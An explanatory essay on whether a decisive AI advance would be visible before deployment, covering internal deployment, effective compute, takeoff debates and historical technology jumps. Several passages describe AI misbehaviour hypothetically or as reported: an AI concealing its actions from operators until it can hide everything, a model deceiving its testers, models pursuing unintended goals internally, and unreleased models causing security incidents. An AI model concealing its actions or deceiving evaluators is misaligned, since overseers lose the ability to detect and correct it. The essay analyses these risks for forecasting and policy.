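# Would a decisive AI advance be visible to the public before it is deployed?

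## What does it mean for an AI advance to be visible before deployment?

An artificial intelligence (AI) advance is visible before deployment if people outside the company developing it can tell that it exists or is on its way before anyone puts the model to use. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models largely in private, and most people first encounter a new model when it goes on sale. Visibility matters most for a *decisive advance*, a gain in capability large enough to give its holder a lasting strategic advantage or to cross a threshold at which severe harm becomes possible. A model that could break into most of the world's computer networks would probably count. So would one that could do the work of a company's whole research staff, since its owner could use it to build the next model faster.

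Much of AI safety policy focuses on the release of a model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, reviewed American and European rules from 2025 and found that they concentrate on systems offered to outside users. This approach resembles ordinary product safety, where a carmaker runs crash tests before it sells a car because the danger falls mainly on the customer. The analogy fails because an AI model can cause harm before release, as METR, a group that tests models for dangerous capabilities, explains in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). A thief can steal a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, as soon as training ends. An employee can misuse the model in secret. The model may pursue goals that nobody intended while it works on the company's own computers. A check just before release comes too late to prevent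 any of this. Even if the company then stops using the model, some risk remains because the stored weights are still worth stealing.

A company may also never release its most powerful model, in which case a rule that takes effect at release would never apply to it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. It also reports that people inside the companies were debating whether to stop releasing their best models and use them only internally.

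*Internal deployment* here means the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. *Release* means making a model available to outside users, whether to everyone or to selected customers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reserves "internal deployment" for systems that only the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) objects that this leaves out models that are on sale but also do sensitive work inside a company. The broader sense suits a question about warning because danger can begin with the first use, whether or not the company later sells the model. The choice of definition also affects *lead time*, the interval between a warning signal and the deployment it warns of. For example, a signal that comes six months before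 release can come a week after staff have started using the model.

### From idea to release

An advance begins as an idea, such as a new network design or a better way to select training data. Anyone can read about it if its inventors publish, but outsiders see nothing if a company keeps it secret. Even a published idea may already be known inside AI companies. The "Chinchilla" scaling laws are rules for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data. Buck recalls in *How useful is the information you get*, an essay for the AI safety group Redwood Research, that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew these rules before DeepMind published them.

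The company next tries the idea on small models, because full-size runs are expensive. Researchers describe the size of a run by its *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, which they count in floating-point operations (FLOP). From a series of small runs they can fit a *scaling law*, a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its data and its training compute. In terms of compute alone, a simple version is

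L(C) = E + a·C⁻ᵇ

where L is the error, C the training compute, E the part of the error that no amount of training removes, and a and b are constants that come from the fit. Extending the curve gives a forecast for a large run that nobody has yet paid for. An outsider without the small runs has no curve to extend.

Researchers compare different kinds of improvements by converting them into compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for doing this. Researchers train one model with compute C and another with the same compute plus the improvement, and measure the performance of both. They then estimate the compute C′ that the old method would have needed to match the improved model. The *compute-equivalent gain* is C′/C. For example, if the improved method at 10²² FLOP matches the old one at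 5 × 10²² FLOP, the gain is 5.

Multiplying training compute by this gain gives *effective compute*, in this case 5 × 10²² FLOP. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used an early version of the idea, asking how far one would have had to scale up 2012 methods to reach 2018 results. Effective compute tracks capability better than raw compute does, but outsiders find it harder to estimate, because someone who counts a company's chips can guess its training compute but not the gain from its methods. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) lists other difficulties: the figure depends on the performance measure chosen, and only a few studies of efficiency gains exist.

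The gain can also change with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore expresses it as a function, f(C), where the new method needs only C/f(C) to match what the old method achieves with C. Suppose both methods obey the formula above with the same E. If they also share the exponent b, f is constant, and a small test correctly measures the gain for a large run. If the new method has the larger exponent, f grows with C, and the small test understates the gain. In the paper's experiments, the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as an older design at one level of error and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. A method whose gain depends on scale is called a *scale-dependent innovation*. Even if its inventors publish everything about it, readers may not be able to tell how important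 it is.

The large training run comes next. Its main stage, pre-training, occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The buildings and their power lines are hard to hide, but companies can easily hide whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions at any given moment. Outsiders know roughly when Anthropic's next big run will start because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had moved from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A warning has to fit within about that time to be useful.

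*Post-training* covers all the training after the main text-prediction stage. It includes reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones. This can turn a language model into a *reasoning model*, which works through many intermediate steps before answering. Advances in post-training leave much less physical evidence. Davidson and colleagues surveyed ways of improving a model after its initial training, some of which need no further training. Most of those they could measure raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Where further training was necessary, it typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run. These figures are rough, come from other people's papers, and predate reasoning models, which need more compute to train. Still, someone monitoring data centres could easily miss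 a large gain of this sort.

Next, staff begin to use the model. Stix and colleagues report that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. According to Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, Anthropic’s Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, was available internally for at least six weeks before its announcement, though Buck puts the gap at one month. Acharya and Delaney warn in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that internal models may be well ahead of public ones in AI research, cybersecurity and biotechnology.

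Kwon and Casper explain that outsiders see so little at this stage because they learn only what the company chooses to disclose about internal use. Once a product is on the market, its users, independent researchers, journalists and competitors all produce evidence about it, whether or not the maker wants them to. The two add that internal use also affects later releases, because a model that helps to design its successor influences how soon the successor arrives.

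Their account slightly understates how much outsiders can see in late 2026. Mills reports that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Unreleased models also caused serious security incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Outsiders can infer from a proof or a break-in that a strong model exists, but they can infer much less about what else it can do, and by then someone is already using it.

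In a limited release, selected customers can try the model on problems of their own. Everyone else depends on what those customers and the company publish, which can be substantial. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic disclosed detailed benchmark results for Mythos, and a leap in its cyber abilities, before releasing it. A general release lets anyone run their own tests.

### Three layers and four audiences

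An advance can therefore be visible in three ways. Outsiders may see its *ingredients* (the ideas, methods and hardware behind it), recognise its *significance*, or know that the *result*, a working model, exists.

An AI advance can be public while only some observers recognise its significance. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced a reasoning model called o3, with record scores on several of the hardest tests then in use. Around the same time, headlines in major newspapers suggested that AI was slowing down. Yet François Chollet, who co-created a prominent benchmark and is known as a sceptic about scaling, called o3 a "genuine breakthrough". Lovely (2025) found in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* that many mainstream news sites had still not mentioned o3 weeks after the announcement.

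Specialists read the papers, can repeat the small experiments and hear the gossip. Buck, who regularly talks to company researchers, guesses that a job inside a leading company would be worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This is one person's estimate, and the gap must be wider for most outsiders, who have fewer contacts. Forecasters extend trends in compute and test scores, so they need good data more than an understanding of any one method. Governments can demand information that nobody else gets, and some now receive confidential reports on internal use, but they may find it harder to judge what they read. The general public learns from products and headlines, and Lovely points out that most people will not notice a model getting better at graduate-level science because they don't do science at that level.

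The line between inside and outside is also not perfectly sharp. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access like an employee's. These evaluators may know of a result that other specialists do not.

An invented case shows how far the answers can diverge. In March a university group publishes a new training method, with all its code. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, a small run, the compute-equivalent gain is 1.2, a saving of about a sixth. Plenty of papers promise as much, and hardly anyone reads this one. Engineers at a large company try the method at three sizes:

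| Training compute (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.2 |
| 10²¹ | 3.8 |
| 10²³ | 12 |
| 10²⁷ (planned run, by extrapolation) | 120 |

The gain roughly triples with every hundredfold increase in compute. In September the company starts the planned run in a data centre that newspapers have already photographed. The result matches the forecast. Staff begin using the model in January, and the company releases it the following October.

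A *capability jump* is progress on a measure beyond what its earlier trend predicted, expressed where possible in years of progress at the old rate. This follows AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the past rate it equals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth of effective compute from pre-training at over tenfold a year. If the trend is taken as tenfold a year and the run was otherwise on trend, an extra factor of 120 in effective compute is a jump of log₁₀ 120, or about 2.1, years.

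Before the company first used the advance in January, the public could see its ingredients but not its significance. The paper had been out for ten months, and newspapers had covered the data centre. A university could probably have afforded a second test at 10²¹ FLOP and seen the gain triple, but nobody outside the company had a reason to run it. The result stayed secret from most people until October. A government that received a confidential report in April would have known six months before the public did, but three months too late to act before first use.

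### Smooth progress and public progress

Arguments about whether AI will take the world by surprise often confuse whether progress is smooth with whether it is public. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose account of continuous progress appears in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, expects merely very powerful AI to come before incredibly powerful AI. He thinks the gap is likely to last years, but neither its length nor anyone's knowledge of it is essential to the definition. Progress could therefore be smooth without being public, with every intermediate model existing inside a single company.

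Suppose a company raises its effective compute tenfold a year, exactly on trend, but releases nothing for eighteen months. Its next public model will have about thirty times the effective compute of the last one. Customers who compare the two will see a leap, but a forecaster who had extended the trend to the release date would have been about right, even without inside information. Smooth progress therefore makes secrecy somewhat less of an obstacle for forecasters, but it does little for people who judge by released products.

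A sudden jump can be publicly visible. If the engineers in the invented case had published their table in the summer, specialists would have known what was coming before the large run began, and the jump would still have equaled two years of progress. The announcement of o3 may be a real example, since o3 beat many earlier records by ten percentage points or more, but we would need the earlier trend on each test to call it a jump in the strict sense.

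An AI advance can be decisive even if it follows the existing trend. If severe harm becomes possible at some level of capability, a model that improves only as much as expected can be the one that reaches it. Even someone who forecast the trend perfectly would need to know what that level is to predict which model will reach it.

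## Why do some expect a visible build-up and others a surprise?

Researchers have argued since at least 2008 about whether the world will get a warning before AI becomes extremely powerful. Much of the argument concerns *takeoff*, the passage from AI that roughly matches people to AI that far exceeds them. Many participants use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that in a slow takeoff people can correct mistakes along the way, though politics and competition will complicate the process as usual. Before a sudden one, conventional wisdom will still put AGI thirty years away, and researchers will have to finish their safety theory before they have a system to test it on.

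### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano expects a build-up that would be hard to miss. His argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) starts from the idea that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds the full version. He then argues that the worse version would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power as the full version. Developers want AI to be useful, so they will use such a system as soon as it is worth using. Extremely powerful AI would therefore arrive in a world where, he writes, "probably everyone is already freaking out".

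Christiano expects the build-up to show in economic growth, with world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% today. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated these claims online. Christiano argued that if a company can raise some sum to train an AI able to take over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that only transformed it, and would have made a fortune in between.

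The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson imagined a firm called UberTool that improves its own tools in private until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which showed the public the computer mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968 and planned to use its tools to build better ones. Engelbart lost most of his funding within a few years. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. In a later interview with AI Impacts, he similarly described ability as doing many small things robustly, and said that it was probably not the right time to work on AI risk.

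Hanson also thought that a winner gets further ahead of its competitors when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and less far ahead when information leaks and firms share standards. He thought leaks were the main reason farming and industry produced winners with smaller leads than the earliest innovations in the history of life did. Visibility is therefore partly a cause of the smooth progress he expects, and his reasoning implies that a leader can get further ahead if AI companies stop publishing.

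### A new idea that few people recognise

Yudkowsky traced his disagreement with Hanson to how much of the AI problem is large insights and how much is unavoidable detail. His main evidence for large insights is human evolution. By his figure, chimpanzees share 95% of our DNA, but they come nowhere near being able to reach the Moon. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for general usefulness, but engineers will select AI for it, so they should find the intermediate designs that evolution skipped. Yudkowsky answers that nobody has shown those designs exist. Human evolution can show that a leap is possible, but it is weak evidence of how likely one is in AI, because it is a single case from a very different kind of search.

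Even a visible build-up may not persuade anyone. Yudkowsky argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people hesitate in an emergency mainly because they fear looking foolish. He cites an experiment in which a student alone in a room with signs of fire acted 75% of the time. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but people respond to it easily because everyone knows what it means. AI has no agreed signal like this, and even scientists close to the work often think a key technology is decades away when it is five years away. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* quotes his conclusion that anyone who waits for certainty will at best act too late to help much.

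A reader on the forum MetaFilter objected that AI has had the opposite problem, since people had been calling it ten years away since before the reader was born. Both complaints can be true, and both are reasons to distrust expert opinion as a warning. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* adds that people once proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as signs that AGI was near, and that AI reached each of them without general agreement that AGI was near.

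Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a more detailed case for a surprise in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He believes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, that large language models lack it, and that somebody will eventually find it. He points to the human brain, whose whole design has to fit in a small genome and whose cortex he regards as more or less one learning algorithm repeated throughout. People with this one design invented farming, science and rockets.

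Byrnes expects the change to be sudden because of two guesses. He thinks a human-level system of this kind could train from scratch on something like one consumer graphics card. He also thinks it would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from a system that looks irrelevant to superintelligence (AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field). At the upper end, thirty people could do that in a year. If he is right, the system would become dangerous before its inventors deployed it, even internally. Once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups could train one, so governments would gain little by monitoring every large data centre.

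In Byrnes's scenario, the ingredients of AGI would be public, but almost everyone would miss their significance. He thinks progress towards AGI depends on researchers who experiment with toy models and put their papers and code online.

One objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable idea. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare, but he cites a few exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. He notes that many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took much work to find. Another objection is that language models will discover the new paradigm themselves, as part of a gradual automation of AI research. Byrnes expects them to help, as other research tools have, but he doubts that they will make the discovery.

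### Ordinary progress behind closed doors

Secrecy could produce a surprise even without a new idea. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that a company could reach AGI within a few years and keep it secret for months. He guesses that companies usually announce a new capability three to nine months after it first exists. They would have reason to wait longer with AGI, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown. Using AI to do the research would also leave fewer people who might talk. Kokotajlo expects the company's leaders to tell the White House, since a president who is already involved is likely to treat a whistleblower as a traitor. A few dozen people would then decide whether the system was safe.

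The record partly supports Kokotajlo. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, which falls within his range, but the known gap for Anthropic's Mythos was closer to one or two months. More than two dozen sources also discussed unreleased models with a reporter, Mills, so the companies are not guarding the secret very closely. Kokotajlo himself compares the situation to the Manhattan Project, which hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Similarly, a rival government might learn of a decisive advance before most elected officials at home do.

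Kokotajlo says he would be wrong if AGI were inherently hard to train in secret, for example because it had to learn from millions of interactions with customers. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, believes something close to this.

### Warning signs for those who measure

Cotra and Narayanan (2025), in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss whether AI can learn practical work without doing it in the real world. Narayanan thinks much of the learning has to happen inside real organisations, where a system meets unusual cases and its mistakes cost money. Because this learning and adoption both take time, he expects the effects on the rest of the world to be gradual whatever happens inside AI companies. If no warning comes, he thinks it will most likely be because people did too little of the right kind of measurement.

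Narayanan's example of a good measurement is the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between automated systems that attacked and defended computers. The American defence research agency DARPA ended it in 2016, and as far as he knew nobody had repeated it. A regular contest could have shown whether attackers were gaining on defenders.

Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, worries that companies will instead use their AI mainly for AI research. They would sell just enough products to keep investors interested and train their systems on simulations and internal work. Most of the effects on everyone else would then come late and close together. She asked Narayanan what should happen if a trial found that AI could guide random high-school students through making smallpox. He hoped earlier tests would have shown the danger approaching. When she asked about getting that result in the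 very first trial, he allowed that some kind of pause might be justified if it would really keep the capability from attackers. Tests give warning only if people start them early and repeat them often, because a gradual improvement can otherwise look like a jump.

Narayanan gave three reasons for expecting continuous progress. He thinks it is the default, and that researchers can make it more likely by how they organise their work. He also said that without continuity, the case for costly precautions resembles a warning that aliens might land tomorrow. This third point is a reason to want evidence before acting, but it does not make continuous progress more likely.

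### How crowded is the field?

Christiano argues that in a crowded field, competitors have already taken the easy gains, so no one can leap far ahead. Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which he says broke the trend in computer Go with little new technology. Christiano replies that individual programmers wrote the earlier Go programs, while a large laboratory built AlphaGo. He would expect a jump worth a few years of progress when serious money enters a neglected field, but not in an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars.

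Yudkowsky replies that the people in a busy field may be working on the wrong things, and that someone could spend a billion dollars on an odd corner of it where nobody else has spent a tenth as much. Christiano doubts that AI has such corners, because a technique that helps with general problem solving should help with the things everyone is already doing. His answer works well for a method that immediately improves existing models a little, but less well for one that is useless until somebody gets all of it right, which is closer to what Byrnes has in mind.

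Byrnes even uses competition as an argument for surprise. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he suggests that researchers quickly approach the best a given method allows, a view he loosely associates with Christiano. If so, they would also get most of the value out of a new paradigm soon after finding it. He calls the history of language models fairly weak evidence for this.

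### Does a new idea have to grow in public view?

Researchers test ideas on small models first, so the inventors of even a brilliant idea should spend more and more on it as they scale it up, and outsiders could notice. This argument doesn't apply to Byrnes's scenario, because he assumes that a graphics card is enough for a decisive advance, which would leave nothing large to build.

If he is wrong, how much warning outsiders get depends on how many spare chips the inventors have. A company that had to build a data centre to exploit a new method would need years, and anyone could photograph the site, but a company that already owned the chips could switch them to the new method without any construction. In the invented case above, only six months passed between the university's paper and the start of the large run, and nothing about the building changed. So the more hardware the industry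 already has, the less outsiders can learn about a new idea from its construction projects.

### Can gradual progress cross a threshold suddenly?

Yudkowsky accepts that every powerful AI will have weaker precursors. He denies that smooth improvement in a technology must produce smooth effects, and his model is the nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is k times the size of the last, then after n generations a starting number N₀ becomes

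N = N₀ · kⁿ

In a nuclear pile, k is the average number of neutrons in the next generation that each neutron produces. If a pile starts with a million neutrons, after 10,000 generations it has about 45 left if k is 0.999 and about 22 billion if k is 1.001. A pile just below the threshold of k = 1 looks almost the same as one just above it, but only the one above it explodes if nobody intervenes.

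AI that improves AI might have a similar threshold. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, 80,000 Hours asks whether doubling the research effort on algorithms at least doubles their quality. Let r be the number of times quality doubles for each doubling of total past research, and suppose that the number of digital researchers grows in proportion to software quality. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is about 11% less time if r is 1.2 and about 19% more if r is 0.8. Estimates from past research are consistent with r being above or below 1, though 80,000 Hours thinks there is a good chance that it is above 1.

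But this loop runs at the speed of research, whereas a generation of neutrons can last a tiny fraction of a second. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take about 6 years with r = 1.2 and about 25 with r = 0.8. That leaves time to react if people know which case they are in, but early on they might not. The first three doublings take 2.7 years in the fast case and 3.6 in the slow one, a difference that could easily be lost in noisy data.

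Christiano replies similarly that AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, so he expects early doublings to take something like a year and later ones to take months. He argues that if a system could improve itself explosively in a day, one that could do so in a month would have existed years earlier and done so first. Even so, his illustrative doubling times of 12, 6 and 3 months add up to less than two years, however long the series continues. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, AI goes from 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

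An AI's behaviour can also change abruptly while its abilities improve smoothly. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators. It does nothing suspicious because they would catch it, but a slightly more capable AI that could hide everything would act. People who wait for a small incident before they worry may therefore never see one. Testing directly for the ability to deceive would help, unless the model also deceived the testers.

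### What would tell these views apart?

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding something to bet on in 2021. Christiano expected income from Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, to start below $10 million a year and then roughly double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if that income stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. He also expects the world economy to stay on trend until the very end, so years of ordinary growth are not evidence against his view. Christiano objected that someone who rules out so little in advance should not claim credit afterwards. Christiano's own forecast is easier to test, because he said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research ever jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

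Byrnes also predicts that language models will never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. If one does, he is wrong about their limits. Strong evidence for his view would be a small system that used very little computing power to learn unfamiliar skills within hours, as people do.

Kokotajlo and Narayanan disagree about whether a company can train a broadly capable AI in private. Narayanan said he would be most convinced that one can if a laboratory developed a real-world skill, such as driving or wedding planning, mostly without real-world practice. That would undercut his main reason for expecting gradual effects and make Kokotajlo's exception less likely to apply.

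Cotra proposed looking at how AI companies use their own systems. Narayanan said his views would change substantially if internal records showed AI working at the level of a team leader, handling purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. He supported requiring companies to disclose such information. They disagree about how much warning the world will get by default, but both would look for it in the same records, most of which the companies have not made public.

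## How often have other technologies jumped without public warning?

The research group AI Impacts spent several years searching the history of technology for sudden progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises the results for 37 trends, such as the heights of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The team found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at once and clearly broke with the earlier trend. Another five each brought between ten and a hundred years of progress: the warship HMS *Warrior*, the Eiffel Tower, a British jet called the Fairey Delta 2, metal pellets shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa.

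### Measuring a jump in years

The calculation is simple, as AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains. Researchers look at the record up to a given point, decide whether it has been growing linearly or exponentially, and work out the average rate of progress g. If the last record was x₀ in year t₀ and the new one is x₁ in year t₁, the size of the jump in years is

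D = (x₁ − x₀)/g − (t₁ − t₀)

For exponential trends, x is the logarithm of the measure. A researcher then judges whether the earlier trend was clear enough to make the jump meaningful.

Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance but only when very cold, are a good example. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* reports that the record temperature rose from about 4 kelvin in 1911 to 35 in 1986, or 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987, a ceramic called YBa₂Cu₃O₇ superconducted at 93 kelvin. That 58-kelvin increase would have taken about 141 years at the earlier rate but took one, so the record was reached about 140 years early.

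Whether a technology counts as having jumped can depend heavily on the curve used to describe earlier progress. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship of 1858, was about 400 years early if ship sizes were growing exponentially. Grace notes that a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date, fits warship sizes better, and against that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

### How common are large jumps?

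AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) examined 38 trends and found at least one large, clear jump in 12 of them (32%). Such jumps happened about once every thousand years in an average trend, but they made up about 14% of all progress.

These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the team deliberately looked for jumps. It collected about ninety suggestions from Facebook, Quora, a cash bounty and image searches for abrupt graphs, and examined those for which it could find data. AI Impacts therefore treats the 32% as a rough upper bound. The bound is rough partly because the team studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period.

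The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had no particular interest in sudden progress. Sempere judged, mostly from the Wikipedia articles, that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the 50 (24%) had jumps that looked big. Sempere guessed that about a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and rounded the resulting 4 in 50 to a 10% chance that a technology ever makes a large, clear jump. For technologies that did make one, the chance per year was about 1%.

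Sempere's sample is fairer, but the judgements are quicker and more subjective. The guess of one third has a little support, since AI Impacts had confirmed large jumps in three of the eight technologies on both lists. For AI, Sempere raised the 10% to about 30%, but admitted having no principled method for the adjustment.

AI Impacts looked at two AI trends and found no jump of ten years or more in either. Chess programs improved smoothly, and AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. AlphaGo is another candidate for a jump, but AI Impacts did not examine Go. Ten years is also a very high threshold in a field that moves this fast. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a ten-year jump means a ten-billion-fold gain. The 2.1-year jump in the invented case above would not count, although it could easily be decisive.

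Jumps were also more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all the others. One plausible reason is that people work hardest on what they care about most, and steady effort produces steady progress. If so, an AI company's main benchmarks should improve more smoothly than a dangerous ability that nobody has been trying to improve.

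### What caused the ten largest, and who could see them coming?

AI Impacts recorded the size of each jump but did not systematically record what people knew beforehand, so the last two columns here are a rough classification based on each event's history.

| Event | Measure | Years of progress | Main cause | Public beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, c. 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Large investment | The building site |
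| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | Large investment | Plans and construction |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Message speed | 2,085 | Investment; a cable that finally reached across | Land telegraphs, failed attempts |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Message speed | 1,335 | Renewed investment | The first cable |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Military demand | Ordinary artillery only |
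| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Travel speed | 351 | Sufficient range | Shorter flights, a newspaper prize |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | Over 100 | New theory | Theory and construction |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 | New phenomenon, huge investment | Early fission papers |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of weapons delivery | About 500 | Sufficient range | Earlier rockets |
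| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 | New phenomenon | Paper on a related ceramic |

The three technologies whose makers hid the whole project are all weapons. For most of the others, anyone interested could have read about the attempt years in advance.

Two of the jumps were predictable from trends. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 was about as fast as an ocean liner, but it could not cross an ocean. It took another sixteen years for aeroplanes to be able to fly the distance, about 1,600 miles. They got faster during that time, so the first one to cross non-stop was about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace points out that anyone following the speed of rockets could also have forecast the intercontinental missile without knowing about the Soviet project. AI might jump in this way if a model gets steadily better at each part of a task but is no use until it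 can do all of them.

New phenomena are harder to predict. Physicists thought their theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, a ceramic superconducted at 35 kelvin, which showed that the limit was wrong and gave specialists about a year's warning of a much larger jump.

Nuclear weapons combined a new phenomenon with an investment of about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, guesses that the money does not explain why the jump was so large. Nuclear reactions release roughly a hundred thousand times as much energy by weight as chemical ones, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, so even a poor first bomb would have been far more powerful than TNT. A reader objected that engineers can make quite feeble nuclear devices, though even those are powerful for their weight. The jump also depends on the measure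 used, since AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar.

Grace also noticed that 15 of the trends sped up sharply at some point, and in 14 of them a change of speed coincided with a jump. After 1987, the superconductor record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41. So a jump may be a useful warning of the next one, even if it surprises everyone.

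### Fission: public first, secret later

Physicists published the discovery of nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in early 1939. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that a few years before the bombs fell, not even physicists generally thought they were possible. One exception was Leo Szilard, who had worried about a nuclear chain reaction since 1933. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* recounts that when Szilard asked Enrico Fermi to keep the new work quiet, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being conservative, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst.

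A bomb was feasible only if each split atom released enough neutrons to split further atoms. In March 1939, Szilard's allies proposed that physicists in America, Britain, France and Denmark send their papers to journals to establish who was first, but delay printing. Leading British physicists agreed. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused, partly because they thought others would break the pact and take the credit and funding. The group also thought the secret was out, because an American news report had wrongly described their discovery as confirming one already announced in America. In April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and both countries started official research.

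Szilard had been unable to stop physicists publishing on fission, but British, French and German physicists stopped after war broke out in September 1939. American physicists set up voluntary censorship in June 1940, without government involvement. By then the discovery of fission, the release of neutrons and the importance of the isotope uranium-235 were all public. The physicists did withhold the practical details, including that carbon absorbs few enough neutrons to be used in a reactor. German scientists measured carbon's absorption wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

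The published papers were enough to alert some Soviet scientists. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, cited recent research, most of it foreign, as evidence that a chain reaction was possible. Georgy Flerov, who had helped discover spontaneous fission in 1940, noticed during the war that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from new foreign journals, according to Scientific Russia's short biography, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb. The Nuclear Museum dates his letters to Stalin and to the physicist Igor Kurchatov to 1942, about three years before the first bomb.

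It is hard to tell how much difference Flerov made. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) says that Soviet spies had been reporting on the Western work since autumn 1941. It credits both intelligence and scientists' advice for the decision to resume uranium research in September 1942. Flerov could infer that a programme probably existed, but not how far it had got or which methods it used.

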